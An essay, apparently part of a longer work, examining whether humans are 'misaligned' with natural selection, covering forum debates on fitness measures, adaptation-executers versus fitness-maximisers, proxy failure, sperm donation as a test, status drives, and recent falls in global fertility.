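Growth from 4 million to 8.2 billion is an increase of about 2,050 times. It took 11,000 years, or 440 generations of twenty-five years, so the average growth per generation was

2,050^(1/440) − 1 ≈ 0.0175

or 1.75 percent. Where two surviving children per couple would have kept the population level, the average couple left about 2.035. That is three or four extra children for every hundred couples. The result doesn't depend much on the starting point, since five million people 12,000 years ago, another common estimate, gives about 1.5 percent.

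The growth was also very uneven. *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses* notes that humanity took barely two centuries to go from one billion to eight, which works out at about 30 percent per generation. From the start of farming until then, growth averaged about 1.3 percent per generation. Before farming, it was almost zero. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and even if it began with only ten thousand people, it could have reached 4 million by the time farming began by growing about 0.05 percent per generation, the equivalent of a thousand couples leaving 2,001 surviving children.

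These are averages over many booms, famines and plagues, but for nearly all of their history, humans were barely better at leaving descendants than chimpanzees in a stable population. Their four orders of magnitude come from a tiny surplus compounded over hundreds of generations, followed by a short period of rapid growth, mainly because fewer children died.

### A gene that wins and ruins its population

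The pseudonymous forum user TekhneMakre was among those who objected to Cannell's post, and argued that evolution favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that raise their total number of copies. TekhneMakre gave an example of how a gene could do the first without the second. The gene makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of it makes every member, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less.

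TekhneMakre gave no numbers, but it is easy to supply some. Let *p* be the gene's frequency, and suppose that each individual reproduces alone and leaves this many surviving offspring:

carriers: 1.1 − 0.3*p*

others: 1.0 − 0.3*p*

While the gene is rare, carriers leave 1.1 offspring, everyone else leaves 1.0, and the population is stable. When half the population has the gene, carriers leave 0.95 and the others 0.85. Carriers always leave 0.1 more, so the gene keeps spreading. The population average is 1 − 0.2*p*, where *p* is the fraction who carry the gene, so it falls as the gene spreads. Starting from one individual in a hundred, the gene reaches half the population in a little under fifty generations, by which time the population has shrunk to about a quarter of its original size. After about thirty-five more generations, nearly everyone has the gene, and a population that started at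 a million is down to a few hundred. It then shrinks by 20 percent a generation until it dies out.

The same process leaves the trees that shade one another with less fruit, but it drives this species extinct.

TekhneMakre also described the opposite gene, which puts its carriers at a disadvantage but helps everybody. With the same numbers and the signs reversed, a population made up only of carriers would grow by 20 percent a generation. Such a population will never exist, because at every stage the carriers have fewer offspring than their neighbours, and the gene dies out.

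With these numbers, the argument holds whether or not the species has room to expand, because an allele gains share when its carriers have more offspring than their rivals. TekhneMakre thought the argument depended on limited room, and that in an expanding habitat selection would come closer to favouring total numbers, at least for a while.

One reply in the thread argued that a gene could cut a population from a million to ten and still get a perfect relative score, if all ten had it. If those ten then died, the score would be meaningless because there would be no population left to measure. Most people would call that an evolutionary failure, but relative frequency can't be used to measure it.

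Cannell's main answer was that extinction cannot count as success on any sensible measure, and that selection also acts on the partly separate local groups that make up a species. A gene that spreads too well by harming its group can die out with the group. He thought this explained why organisms have so many defences against retroviruses and transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome).

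Hamilton's rule tells us how far this protection goes. In the example, having the gene gains its carrier 0.1 offspring and costs its neighbours 0.3 between them. If those neighbours are related to the carrier by *r*, the gene spreads only if

0.1 > 0.3*r*

that is, only if relatedness is below one third. In small groups of close kin, selection would remove the gene. In a large population that mixes freely, *r* is zero and nothing stops it. Living in groups therefore protects a species only so far as the neighbours who suffer the harm are relatives.

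Defences against transposons are a poor example of selection between groups. Another commenter gave a simpler explanation for the similar case of *gene drives*, which are genes that get into more than their fair share of the offspring. The other genes in the same body lose out, so any of them that suppresses the drive benefits immediately. Ordinary selection within the species can therefore produce such a defence.

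Selection between species does happen. Most all-female animal species are young, probably because lineages that stop reproducing sexually tend to die out early. But a mammal species typically lasts about a million years, long enough for selection among its members to act over tens or hundreds of thousands of generations. Differences in extinction can determine which species remain, but it is hard to see how they could have produced anything as intricate as a brain. TekhneMakre similarly argued that selection within species accounts for the great majority of adaptation. TekhneMakre also objected that if one takes an extreme result and declares that it was the target all along, no result could ever count as a miss. Cannell could fairly answer that he had said extinction would count as a miss.

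### Persistence as the standard

Katja Grace has proposed a broader standard. She argues that natural selection, in its widest sense, favours whatever tends to exist. This includes genes that get copied, but also tools that are easy to imitate, memorable ideas, and rocks that have come to rest at the bottom of a mountain. If humans were selected for existence, they can do well by lasting, even without families of fifty children. She thinks they have a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies, although they might also destroy themselves. She finds it surprising that their prospects are this good, given that their urges took shape in conditions that ended long ago.

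Readers objected that this is not what selection does. The Price equation has no term for a population's continued existence. In TekhneMakre's example, the covariance between having the gene and having offspring stays positive while the species shrinks towards extinction, as long as one individual without the gene remains to compare with the carriers. Another reader observed that surviving and expanding are useful for almost any purpose, so a species that does both need not have evolved to aim at either.

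Both objections seem right to me, or at least I can't see how Grace's standard avoids them; a lump of granite does better on it than any animal. Humans also have only a modest record on it so far. They have lasted three hundred thousand years, which is short for a mammal species, while *Homo erectus* lasted well over a million. When Grace says that humans are doing astonishingly well, she is relying on what they may do next.

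### Does evolution have a standard at all?

Cannell and TekhneMakre resumed the argument in October 2023 in a written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. TekhneMakre suggested that they had been talking about two different processes. "General Evolution" is the tendency of anything that copies itself, such as a gene, a virus or a catchy idea, to become common. A "Lineage Evolution" is the history of a single line of descent, from the first living thing to one present species. If General Evolution has a target, it is something like a world full of things that copy themselves, and eight billion humans fit that very well. In the human lineage, however, selection favoured genes that made their bearers better than their contemporaries at passing those genes on, and most people today do not devote themselves to anything like that. TekhneMakre thought the lineage was the right thing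 to look at because nearly all of the design of humans came from it.

Cannell replied that this was irrelevant unless it led to a different target on which humans score badly. He compared evolution to a large company, which as a whole still pursues profit even though most of its innovation may come from internal rivalry. But a company's managers can change the rules for promotion if the wrong people keep rising, while nobody can do this for a species, so the harmful gene can keep spreading until the species goes extinct.

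Cannell also proposed a test of how much the mismatch between what human brains pursue and what evolution favours has mattered. Human brains have been reshaping the world in pursuit of their goals for about 10,000 years. If the result is a world with a great many humans, any mismatch must have had only small effects. It doesn't matter that many individuals fail to reproduce, since in plenty of species most individuals never reproduce.

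TekhneMakre answered that technology gives people power, and that for the time being power produces more copies of human DNA, whatever people want it for. To use invented numbers, if technology made people ten thousand times better at getting what they want, and only a tenth of what they want happened to produce descendants, their descendants would still multiply a thousandfold. A powerful enough species can therefore score high despite a large mismatch. Cannell objected, correctly, that "for the time being" assumes a future that hasn't happened, but the point about power doesn't depend on that phrase.

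Cannell and TekhneMakre also disagreed about what to compare the score with. Cannell counted any score far above extinction as a success. TekhneMakre wanted to compare how much people have spread their genes with how much they could have, given their opportunities, if they had been trying. When a commenter under Cannell's original post guessed that humanity would end up with about 1 percent of the maximum possible, Cannell answered that nobody calls a person with $100 billion a failure at being rich just because the conceivable maximum is $100 trillion. Neither side really disputes that humans score far above zero and far above the average ape, but far below the maximum.

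By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre no longer thought it made sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, but had not adopted Cannell's position either. TekhneMakre's reason was that evolution has no *utility function*, meaning a ranking of possible futures that an agent tries to move up. TekhneMakre compared evolution to a computer program that searches for fast chip layouts and reliably finds them, but has no preferences about what happens to the rest of the world. TekhneMakre suggested the term "selection-misalignment" for the remaining complaint, that a process selected hard for one thing and produced an agent that pursues another.

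Cannell did not accept this. He pointed out that programmers write evolutionary algorithms with an explicit fitness function, and that natural selection also moves DNA in a consistent direction, which he called its utility function. But a consistent direction at each step does not rank the outcomes those steps lead to. Selection favors the harmful gene in every generation, even though the population eventually dies out as a result. TekhneMakre's argument is more convincing, but it is a problem for both camps, because if evolution does not rank outcomes, humans can neither have failed nor succeeded by its standards. On the scale Cannell chose, the human score of more than ten thousand is still striking.

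### From the species back to the person

A large population does not show that its members have high inclusive fitness. The clearest example is relative fitness, which always averages exactly 1 across a population, whether that population is eight billion humans or the thousand or so mountain gorillas listed in *Ape Population Abundance Estimates*.

Average absolute fitness is higher in a growing population, but for most of human history the difference was tiny, since the average couple left about 2.001 surviving children instead of 2. People also vary widely around that average, so a village can double in size while half its families die out.

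Inclusive fitness is even further from the headcount, because it leaves out children who survive through help from strangers. A child saved by a vaccine adds to the population but to nobody's inclusive fitness. The parents' inclusive fitness excludes the child because the child survived through someone else's help, and the inventor's excludes the child because the inventor's relatedness to the family is zero. (One could instead treat the vaccine as part of everyone's environment and count the child towards the parents' inclusive fitness. But if every family benefits equally, nobody's alleles gain on anyone else's.) Much of the population growth of the past two centuries came from help of this kind, such as clean water, fertiliser and medicine, most of which reached people unrelated to those who developed it.

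The table sets out the standards that people in this debate have used.

| Standard | What it counts | How humans do |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive fitness of individuals | A person's offspring, leaving out those owed to others' help, plus extra offspring given to others, weighted by relatedness | Varies from person to person; the size of the population does not reveal it |
| Relative gene frequency | One allele's share among its rivals in the same population | Some alleles gain and others lose; the shares always add up to 100 percent, so the species has no overall score |
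| Total copies | Human bodies, or copies of the genes that set humans apart | About 8.2 billion bodies, roughly 75,000 times the average for other great apes |
| Biomass | The weight of living tissue | About 400 million tonnes, several times all wild mammals and close to cattle, but only about 3 percent of animal life |
| Persistence | How long the species, or something it leaves behind, continues to exist | About 300,000 years so far, which is short for a mammal; anything more is a forecast |

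## Why evolved drives are not a drive for fitness

We can't tell what people are trying to do from how many of them there are, or from how selection shaped them. Biologists argued about this long before anyone connected it to AI. In the 1980s, one group of researchers studied human evolution by checking whether people's present behaviour raised their present fitness. They reasoned that organisms evolved to maximise inclusive fitness, so people should be doing it now. A finding that villagers help close kin more than distant kin would support their view.

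The anthropologist Donald Symons thought this confused design with results. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), he argued that whether a trait is an adaptation depends on how selection shaped it, not on how many children its owner has. A childless man's heart is as much an adaptation for pumping blood as that of his brother with six children.

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides expressed the same idea by calling organisms "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". Selection works on averages over many lives, so it cannot adjust what one person does in one situation. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* uses taste as an example. If taste buds maximised fitness, someone on a diet with too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Yudkowsky brought the phrase into the discussion of AI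 with his essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, published on 11 November 2007. He also warned against thinking that people today do whatever would have spread their genes in a band of hunter-gatherers, since people don't calculate that either.

One commenter objected that this confuses two levels of explanation. It is like insisting that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, executes instructions and does not try to win, when executing instructions is how it tries to win. But evolved drives differ from Deep Blue in new conditions. Deep Blue still searches for winning moves in a position that nobody has ever played, whereas the tongue responds to the sugar in a new kind of biscuit whether or not eating it helps anyone leave more descendants.

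### Why there are many drives

It isn't obvious why selection produced tongues like this. Yudkowsky thought that the organism he imagined in *Thou Art Godshatter*, which pursues only inclusive fitness, is possible in principle. Even without hunger, it would eat if it knew that starving creatures leave no descendants. It would also do things that humans find appalling. A grandmother, for example, would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family, and then kill herself.

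One reason such creatures never evolved is that fitness takes so long to show. In Yudkowsky's example, an animal eats sweet food in autumn and stores it as fat, which gets it through the winter so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. An animal learns mostly from what happens soon after it acts. It could not learn to eat apples from the number of young it had the following year, but it can learn from their pleasant taste, which it notices at once. Quintin Pope made a similar point in a comment on Nate Soares's post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). A brain that got its reward only when its fitness rose would get very few rewards, and they would come far too late to tell which of its thousands of actions had led to them.

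Pope thought a more basic obstacle was that nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness, since selection can make people feel good about something only if their brains can represent it. Even an ancestor who had the concept and tried to maximise inclusive fitness would probably have done badly without knowing how much reproductive success depends on things like reciprocal altruism (helping someone who will later return the favour) and costly signalling (proving one's quality with a display that a weaker rival couldn't manage). Biologists worked this out only in the last century.

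Our ancestors had been learning from rewards such as food and sex for many millions of years before they could reason about distant consequences. Yudkowsky argued that using the new reasoning to get more of those rewards was a fairly small change. Replacing them all with a single goal would have meant rebuilding the whole system, and selection can only build in small steps, each of which has to improve fitness.

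Calculation also takes time and effort. TekhneMakre, in the discussion under Soares's post, mentioned the psychologists' idea of the "cognitive miser", who thinks no more than necessary. Someone who pulls a hand out of the fire because it hurts doesn't have to work out how a burn would affect the number of grandchildren they will have.

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the economists Luis Rayo and Arthur Robson (2012) gave a different explanation, which does not depend on anyone being slow or ignorant of biology. They asked why people care about food for its own sake and not just as a means to offspring. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for fitness, but it cannot have established where the food is today, which the individual knows. If selection makes individuals want food, they can use what they know to get it. For example, a woman who likes berries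 and can see which bushes are full can feed herself without knowing how eating berries affects her chances of having grandchildren.

All these explanations are consistent with drives that worked extremely well. They imply only that the drives worked because of conditions they did not respond to.

### How a proxy fails

A *proxy* is something that people pursue for its own sake and that used to correlate with fitness. An invented example shows how that correlation can end.

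Ada follows her drives. She has sex because she likes it, and she loves her children once they arrive. Beth cares only about fitness and has sex only when it is likely to lead to a child. They are equally healthy, their village has no contraception, and each raises four children. Selection acts on the number of children, so it cannot favour Beth, and if her calculations take an hour a day that she could have spent finding food, it will favour Ada.

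Then contraception reaches the village and nothing else changes. Ada has as much sex as before, but she can now choose when to have children. She decides to have two, because she also wants sleep, friends and a tidy house. Beth has no reason to use contraception.

| Children raised | Ada, who follows her drives | Beth, who calculates fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Without contraception | 4 | 4 |
| With contraception | 2 | 4 |

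Ada's wants have not changed, and neither has her success in satisfying them. If anything, she is happier.

We can follow the correlation itself by looking at Ada's neighbours, who differ in how much they want sex. Score a weak drive 1, a middling one 2 and a strong one 3, and suppose that without contraception these women raise three, four and five children. The covariance between the strength of the drive and the number of children is then

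[(1 − 2)(3 − 4) + (2 − 2)(4 − 4) + (3 − 2)(5 − 4)] / 3 = ⅔

Suppose that with contraception, all three raise two children, as Ada does. The number of children no longer varies with the drive, so the covariance is zero. By the Price equation, selection now favors neither a stronger sex drive nor a weaker one, so the next generation will want sex about as much as this one.

The failure therefore happens in four steps. Over a long range of past conditions, people with the drive leave more descendants, so it spreads. Then conditions change. The drive stays the same, because selection needs many generations to alter it and a new technology can arrive in one. Satisfying the drive then adds less to fitness than it used to, or nothing.

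How much fitness suffers depends on the other drives. Ada still raises two children because she wants children as well as sex. If she wanted only sex, she would have none.

### Soares's offers

Ada and Beth are easy to tell apart because the example specifies what each of them wants. Soares suggested ways for real people to find out which of the two they are more like.

In one, somebody offers to operate on your brain and replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that uses calculation to do whatever that enjoyment evolved to do, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. The module takes account of longer-term consequences than the feeling did. If you worry that people will find you less attractive without a love of art, the surgeon will make you more attractive in other ways to cancel this out. A fitness maximiser would accept the operation.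 Soares wouldn't, and he asked readers who were also reluctant whether they had really decided by estimating how many descendants they would have.

In the harsher version, you die now, and something takes over your atoms and does nothing but spread your genes as much as is physically possible. For a fitness maximiser, hardly any offer would be better.

Some readers did not accept the surgery as a test. One pointed out that letting strangers operate on your brain is usually bad for your fitness, so a sensible fitness maximiser would also refuse. The same reader added that you generally can't learn what an intelligent being wants by asking it about hypothetical offers. Another answered that people can still ask themselves the question in private.

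Shoshannah Tekofsky, who took the other side from Soares for a while, thought the surgery was putting people off. She replaced it with an imaginary pill that makes you crave exactly the foods your body needs, and expected many people to take it. One reader said he gladly would, because he had been trying to lose weight and would enjoy a longer life. He had not considered that he might have more children. The pill removed the fear of surgery, but his reasons for wanting it were still not those of a fitness maximiser.

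The offer of replacement is more informative, because it would bring an enormous gain in fitness while taking away almost everything else a person might care about. It is still a thought experiment, so people answer without facing the consequences of their choice.

### The sperm bank

TekhneMakre observed that sperm banks pay men to donate, while a man who wanted to maximise his fitness would gladly pay for the chance. TekhneMakre also asked how many men have even had their sperm tested.

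The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this point in a comment on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Some sperm donors have hundreds of children, and nothing sets them apart except an unusual urge to have many offspring. A man who could have two hundred children but has only two gives up 99 percent of his possible fitness. He can work this out in a minute, but Gwern noted that he would still go on reading the comment instead of acting on it.

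Some men have fathered many children by donating sperm. *Ethical sperm donation*, an essay on Gwern's website, describes one who tracked his 70 children in a spreadsheet and appears to have passed 200 by 2013. It also quotes an article saying that the average donor at Cryos, the largest Danish sperm bank, can assume he has fathered 25.

Martin Randall, another commenter, looked into how easy it is to become a sperm donor. He found that sperm banks accept between 1 and 10 percent of applicants, that customers pass over many of those accepted, and that donors have to abstain from orgasm between regular donations, which makes it harder to find a partner. He still counted the test as evidence against maximisation, but thought it was less conclusive than it had seemed. TekhneMakre thought it still felt conclusive.

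Some rough arithmetic supports TekhneMakre. If an applicant has a one in twenty chance of acceptance and an accepted donor averages 25 children, an applicant can expect an average of 1.25 children. That is more than half the number most couples in rich countries have in a lifetime, and applying takes some forms and a test. Men whom every sperm bank turns down can donate privately. Another commenter estimated that each private donation costs about $125, mostly for overnight shipping, and has about a 10 percent chance of pregnancy. That comes to roughly $1,250 per pregnancy, and the recipient often pays. These figures are from different sources and countries, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for a fitness maximiser to be right to ignore sperm donation entirely.

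Maximising fitness is harder for women, but Ben Pace described how they might try. Rich women would have their eggs removed and pay other women to carry hundreds or thousands of their children. There would be a large market for this, and the population would be many times its current size. Tekofsky replied that any woman who tried it would face public outrage and legal trouble, and that her children might suffer too. Those are good reasons not to be the only woman doing it, but they don't explain why so few people want to, since a society of maximisers would hardly be outraged.

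A person can have high inclusive fitness without trying to maximise it. One commenter cited Genghis Khan and modern sperm donors as evidence that evolution has maintained a group of humans who explicitly pursue fitness, but Genghis Khan could have had his many children by pursuing power and women, as a great many rulers have.

Fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm on patients seem a better example of people pursuing fitness itself, since they went to some trouble and took a serious risk. Gwern was not convinced, because as far as he knew, none of them had spent any of his considerable income on having more children. A doctor with a few million dollars could have paid for a dozen surrogate mothers. A sperm donor who tracks his two hundred children in a spreadsheet may come closer, but a very strong form of the ordinary wish for children could explain even his behaviour.

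Randall also objected that a theory on which people have a hundred small drives can explain almost any behaviour after the fact. If a man donates sperm, he had a drive to help strangers or to have children, and if he doesn't, some other drive was stronger. The sperm-bank test is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people maximise fitness, but much weaker evidence for any particular list of drives.

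### Caring without maximising

In October 2022, on the day Soares published his post, Tekofsky wrote an essay arguing that some people are fitness maximisers, though they are a minority and not very good at it. Her examples were people she knew, mostly women, who made every major decision with the number and quality of their children in mind. They chose partners who were healthy and likely to be good parents, or gave up careers that would not fit with a family.

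Rob Bensinger asked what these parents would do if raising their children in poverty, or to be less happy and less stable, would lead to more grandchildren. A parent who wanted only to maximise descendants would at least be tempted, so a parent who recoils from the idea wants something else, either instead of descendants or in addition to them.

Tekofsky also said that pregnancy had led her to experience herself as a kind of organism extending over generations, and that it seemed plainly wrong to her to say this had nothing to do with fitness. TekhneMakre agreed that the experience pointed at something deep, but thought it was evidence for the opposite conclusion. A fitness maximiser would have felt this way before she was pregnant, and about her cousins too, though less strongly, in proportion to their relatedness. A feeling that begins with pregnancy and attaches to one's own child looks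 like maternal love, which selection favoured because it increased fitness, but which doesn't involve calculating fitness.

She withdrew the essay after the discussion. She had used "optimiser" in its everyday sense, to mean someone who does the best they can with the means they have, and had even included people who know the best course but are too frightened to take it. The others meant something stricter. For TekhneMakre, a real optimiser keeps up an open-ended, inventive search for new ways to get much more of what it wants.

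A maximiser in the strict sense does not have to succeed. One participant imagined a man of average intelligence who, after a science-fiction mutation, cares only about reproducing. He tries to have children by sleeping with as many women as possible. When someone tells him that a sperm clinic would get better results, he gives up sex immediately. He was a maximiser all along, even though his first strategy was poor. Tekofsky's friends would presumably not give up sex for that reason, and neither would most sperm donors.

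People can still care about having descendants. Soares wrote that most people probably care about having children, and care about those children very much. He thought this was compatible with his claim, because someone who cares about children and also about art and food will trade one against another, which a fitness maximiser would not do.

Cannell remarked that people cared about bloodlines long before they knew about genes. James Payor made a similar point under Soares's post, saying that ancestral humans had some sense of the number of their descendants and the power of their family, and that he shared some of these values. Pope agreed that they had such concepts and replied that this is what one would expect. People care about the nearest thing to fitness that their ancestors could think about, and they are more likely to care about it than about fitness itself because their ancestors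 could think about it.

Continuing a family line can differ considerably from propagating genes. In many societies that trace descent through men, a man's line continues through his son's sons but not his daughter's, though he is equally related to both. Roman nobles without an heir adopted one, often a grown man, and thought the family had been saved. Concern for a bloodline is strong evidence that people care about something close to gene propagation, but these customs are evidence that it is not quite the same thing.

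### Sotala's moths

Kaj Sotala thinks the whole comparison starts from a mistake. According to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, selection favored particular traits, which people still have, and never fitness itself, so it is no surprise that people don't aim at fitness.

His breeder of pale moths illustrates the first half of the argument. Pale alleles rise from 60 to 67.5 percent of the total in one generation. If those moths then mate at random and the breeder applies the same rule again, he will let about 84 in every hundred breed, up from 80. Average fitness has risen, but the figures only measure how strongly he favours pale moths.

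Suppose he now applies the same rule in favour of dark moths. The share he allows to breed immediately drops to about 66 in a hundred, although no moth has changed. As dark moths become more common, average fitness rises again. One could say that selection increased fitness both times, but the second time it reversed the earlier shift towards pale moths.

Sotala argues that the calculation is the same when birds do the selecting, and he has some support in the technical literature. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each of them fitness can measure the intensity of selection. It adds that one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

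A commenter agreed about the equations but not about the conclusion. The breeder could choose pale or dark at random, and whichever colour he chose would then have the higher fitness. In the wild, though, dark moths spread on sooty trees because birds miss them, and if pale moths had been harder to see, they would have spread instead. Survival and reproduction therefore explain which colour spreads, and it seems reasonable to say that selection favours them and not the colour. The reply is good, but it does not show that selection should have produced minds that want fitness.

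The second half of Sotala's argument is that selection must have given people a desire to have children and a desire to protect them, each for its own sake, as well as a desire for sex. Sex alone was never enough, because a baby dies unless somebody wants to look after it, and people in foraging societies limited their families by neglect and infanticide long before the pill. He is answering writers who use contraception as proof that humans have escaped evolution's control, and who often write as though selection had given people only a desire for sex. The desires to have and protect children are still strong. He cites a 2022 poll in which 22 percent of people neither had children nor wanted any, which leaves 78 percent who had or wanted them.

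In his view, selection gave people many desires and a complicated way of weighing them against one another, which depends on culture and circumstances. Someone who decides against children and writes novels is still weighing desires in this way, as is someone who plays computer games for the story, the company or the pleasure of being good at something, so neither is a sign of a malfunction. Selection for caring about offspring did mostly produce people who care about offspring.

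The commenter who raised the point about the hat accepted nearly all of this but thought it missed the danger. Drives differ in how closely they specify behaviour. Breathing is at one extreme, where the drive and the behaviour are almost the same. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are at the other. They specify hardly any actions, so people have to work out how to satisfy them. When circumstances change, an abstract drive can therefore produce actions that nobody has taken before.

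The commenter's example is the eradication of smallpox. For nearly all of history, no one could eradicate a disease, and people attributed disease to the gods or learned to live with it. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, they were mass-producing vaccines and setting up international bodies to distribute them. The drives behind this were old and only the means were new, though an observer might have concluded that humans had suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate diseases. Similarly, someone could find all the old drives in modern people and learn nothing about what those drives will lead them to do.

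Sotala replied that he had been arguing against a stronger claim. He accepted that a drive keeps operating whether or not it still serves the purpose it evolved for, so behaviour may drift by some unknown amount. But he did not accept that human history shows a drift so large that the original aim is unrecognisable. He argued that an ancient audience would have cheered the doctors who eradicated smallpox, and that modern readers can still follow the motives of the characters in *Gilgamesh*. The commenter answered that the argument had only ever depended on the weaker claim.

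Sotala is persuasive about motives. But our ancestors would easily have seen the appeal of contraception, so whether they would understand us is a poor test of whether our drives still spread our genes. Sotala granted that birth rates have fallen below replacement in many places, though he gave more weight to the desire for children that most individuals still have. That is reasonable for judging what people want, but birth rates are better evidence of how many copies of their genes they leave.

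### The case of status

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* offers status as an example of an abstract goal that selection did give people. This is evidence against the missing concept being part of the reason that people don't pursue fitness, because selection should then have had trouble giving them any abstract goal. The things that confer status vary enormously, and include money, military success, technical skill and, among scientists, citations. People still learn what confers status where they live, and many seek it by spending decades in careers their ancestors could not have imagined.

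The author later called the post badly written and restated its claim more narrowly, using a comparison to sexual attraction. Heterosexual men tend to respond to particular features of women, such as smooth skin, that used to be signs of youth and health. A man who learns that a woman is infertile does not find her any less beautiful. Nobody can list similar sights and sounds for status, and people compete for it even on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. So selection can apparently give people an abstract concept as a long-term goal, which they then work out how to pursue.

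Critics objected that people may appear to seek status only because we use the word "status" for whatever they turn out to seek. One commenter noted that grooming is a mark of status in some primates, but learning this had not led the commenter to seek out more grooming. Another distinguished planning years ahead for status, which people certainly do, from having a single, exactly specified goal. Most people have a collection of loosely related motives in this area, and nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether those motives amount to seeking it.

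Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the brain and AI, has proposed that the brain produces a reward when someone, especially a friend or an idol, feels good while thinking about or dealing with us. The reward starts with people in the same room and extends to similar situations, such as a friendly comment online. He calls this a trick that works for some social goals but could not work for certain other concepts, including inclusive fitness. It may also fail if people become attached to artificial friends who flatter them all day, because they would get approval without social standing.

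The claim that the drive for status has carried over to modern life better than the sex drive rests partly on two different standards. The sex drive is judged by whether it still produces babies, but the status drive only by whether people still seek status. By the second standard, the sex drive has also done well, since people still want sex and many get it. Applying the first standard to status would take birth records, not evidence about motives, to show whether high status still leads to more surviving children. The example does weaken the claim that evolution could never have given people an abstract goal, but it doesn't change how slowly fitness shows itself or how hard it is to calculate.

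### Fitness maximisation as a null hypothesis

Some biologists still start by assuming that organisms maximise their inclusive fitness. A chapter in *Evolution and Rationality*, a 2012 collection edited by Samir Okasha and Ken Binmore, takes as its null hypothesis that people, like all organisms, behave in ways that reveal this maximisation as their ultimate goal. Researchers keep a null hypothesis until the evidence forces them to give it up.

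The chapter claims that selection has largely settled what people find pleasant and unpleasant, and that this steers them towards behaviour that is good for their fitness. In its account, people can choose how to satisfy their desires but not which desires they have. The claim is less bold than it sounds, because the chapter does not say that people are aware of fitness as a goal, intend to maximise anything, or reach the maximum. Symons and Yudkowsky could agree with most of it.

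Soares's offers cannot refute the chapter's hypothesis, because they concern what people say they want and the hypothesis is about what people do. The sperm bank example could count against it, because almost everyone ignores an easy, well-known option that would raise fitness a great deal. A defender can reply that the hypothesis doesn't require people to maximize fitness, or that sperm banks are too recent for selection to have had any effect. But a defender who gives the second answer accepts that people carry out old adaptations, and if the first answer is always available, no evidence could count against the hypothesis.

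The claim can be refuted only if it makes a prediction in advance. Researchers could work out which family size or pattern of help would leave the most descendants in a given population, considering the food, dangers and choices people actually have, and then see what people do. If people fall well short of the best result only where conditions are new, their drives probably suited the old conditions. If they fall just as far short where life still resembles the conditions that shaped their drives, that would count against even the modest version of the claim.

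Biologists and anthropologists also disagree about what a shortfall would mean. *Applying evolutionary theory to human behaviour* (Brown and Richerson, 2014) compares how three fields explain behaviour that lowers fitness. Human behavioural ecologists usually expect people to adjust well to present conditions, so they look first for an overlooked benefit. Evolutionary psychologists expect old drives to misfire in new surroundings. Researchers who study cultural evolution add that a habit can spread by imitation even when it leaves those who adopt it with fewer children. Any of these explanations could apply to a couple who stop at one child.

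## What falling birth rates show

So many couples now stop at one child that birth rates have fallen in most of the world. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite this decline as evidence about human motives, along with the observation that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. They conclude that what people care about has recently become detached from reproductive fitness.

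Birth rates are better evidence than motives of how many gene copies people leave, but they are hard to interpret. A couple with one child may be giving up most of the fitness they could have had. They may also have higher fitness than neighbours with no children, or may end up with more grandchildren by investing more in one child than they would have had by raising three.

### How far they have fallen

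The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates applied throughout her life. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world rate at 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990, with more than half of all countries below 2.1. The UN Population Fund's 2026 report gives 2.2, according to Philstar's *UN agency* (2026). The next full UN revision was due in 2026 but has been delayed to 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, so the UN's figures don't include some steep recent falls.

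The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick tried to correct for this in *Terra Incognita*, an August 2026 paper. Qazinform reported their main results in *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. The UN estimates global fertility in 2026 at 2.23 children per woman, and their adjustment for the latest birth registrations from countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines lowers this to 2.19 at most. They put the global replacement rate at 2.20 rather than the usual 2.1, because mortality and the ratio of boys to girls differ between countries. Fertility may therefore have already fallen just below replacement, a decade before the UN expected, though they accept that such a small difference could be measurement error.

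Population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade ago. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about nine billion around 2056. The UN has moved closer to their lower forecast, cutting its projection for 2100 from 11.21 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in the 2024 edition.

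| Place | Year | Children per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Niger | 2024 | about 6 |
| World | 2026 | about 2.2 |
| Philippines | 2025 | 1.7 |
| Mexico | 2025 | 1.51 |
| Iran | 2025 | 1.35 |
| Colombia | 2025 | 1.01 |
| China | 2025 | just under 1 (unofficial) |
| Thailand | 2025 | 0.87 |
| South Korea | 2025 | 0.80 |

Niger has one of the highest birth rates in the world, and the UN expects its population to double between 2024 and 2054, according to the press release for *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). The countries with the lowest birth rates are no longer all rich.

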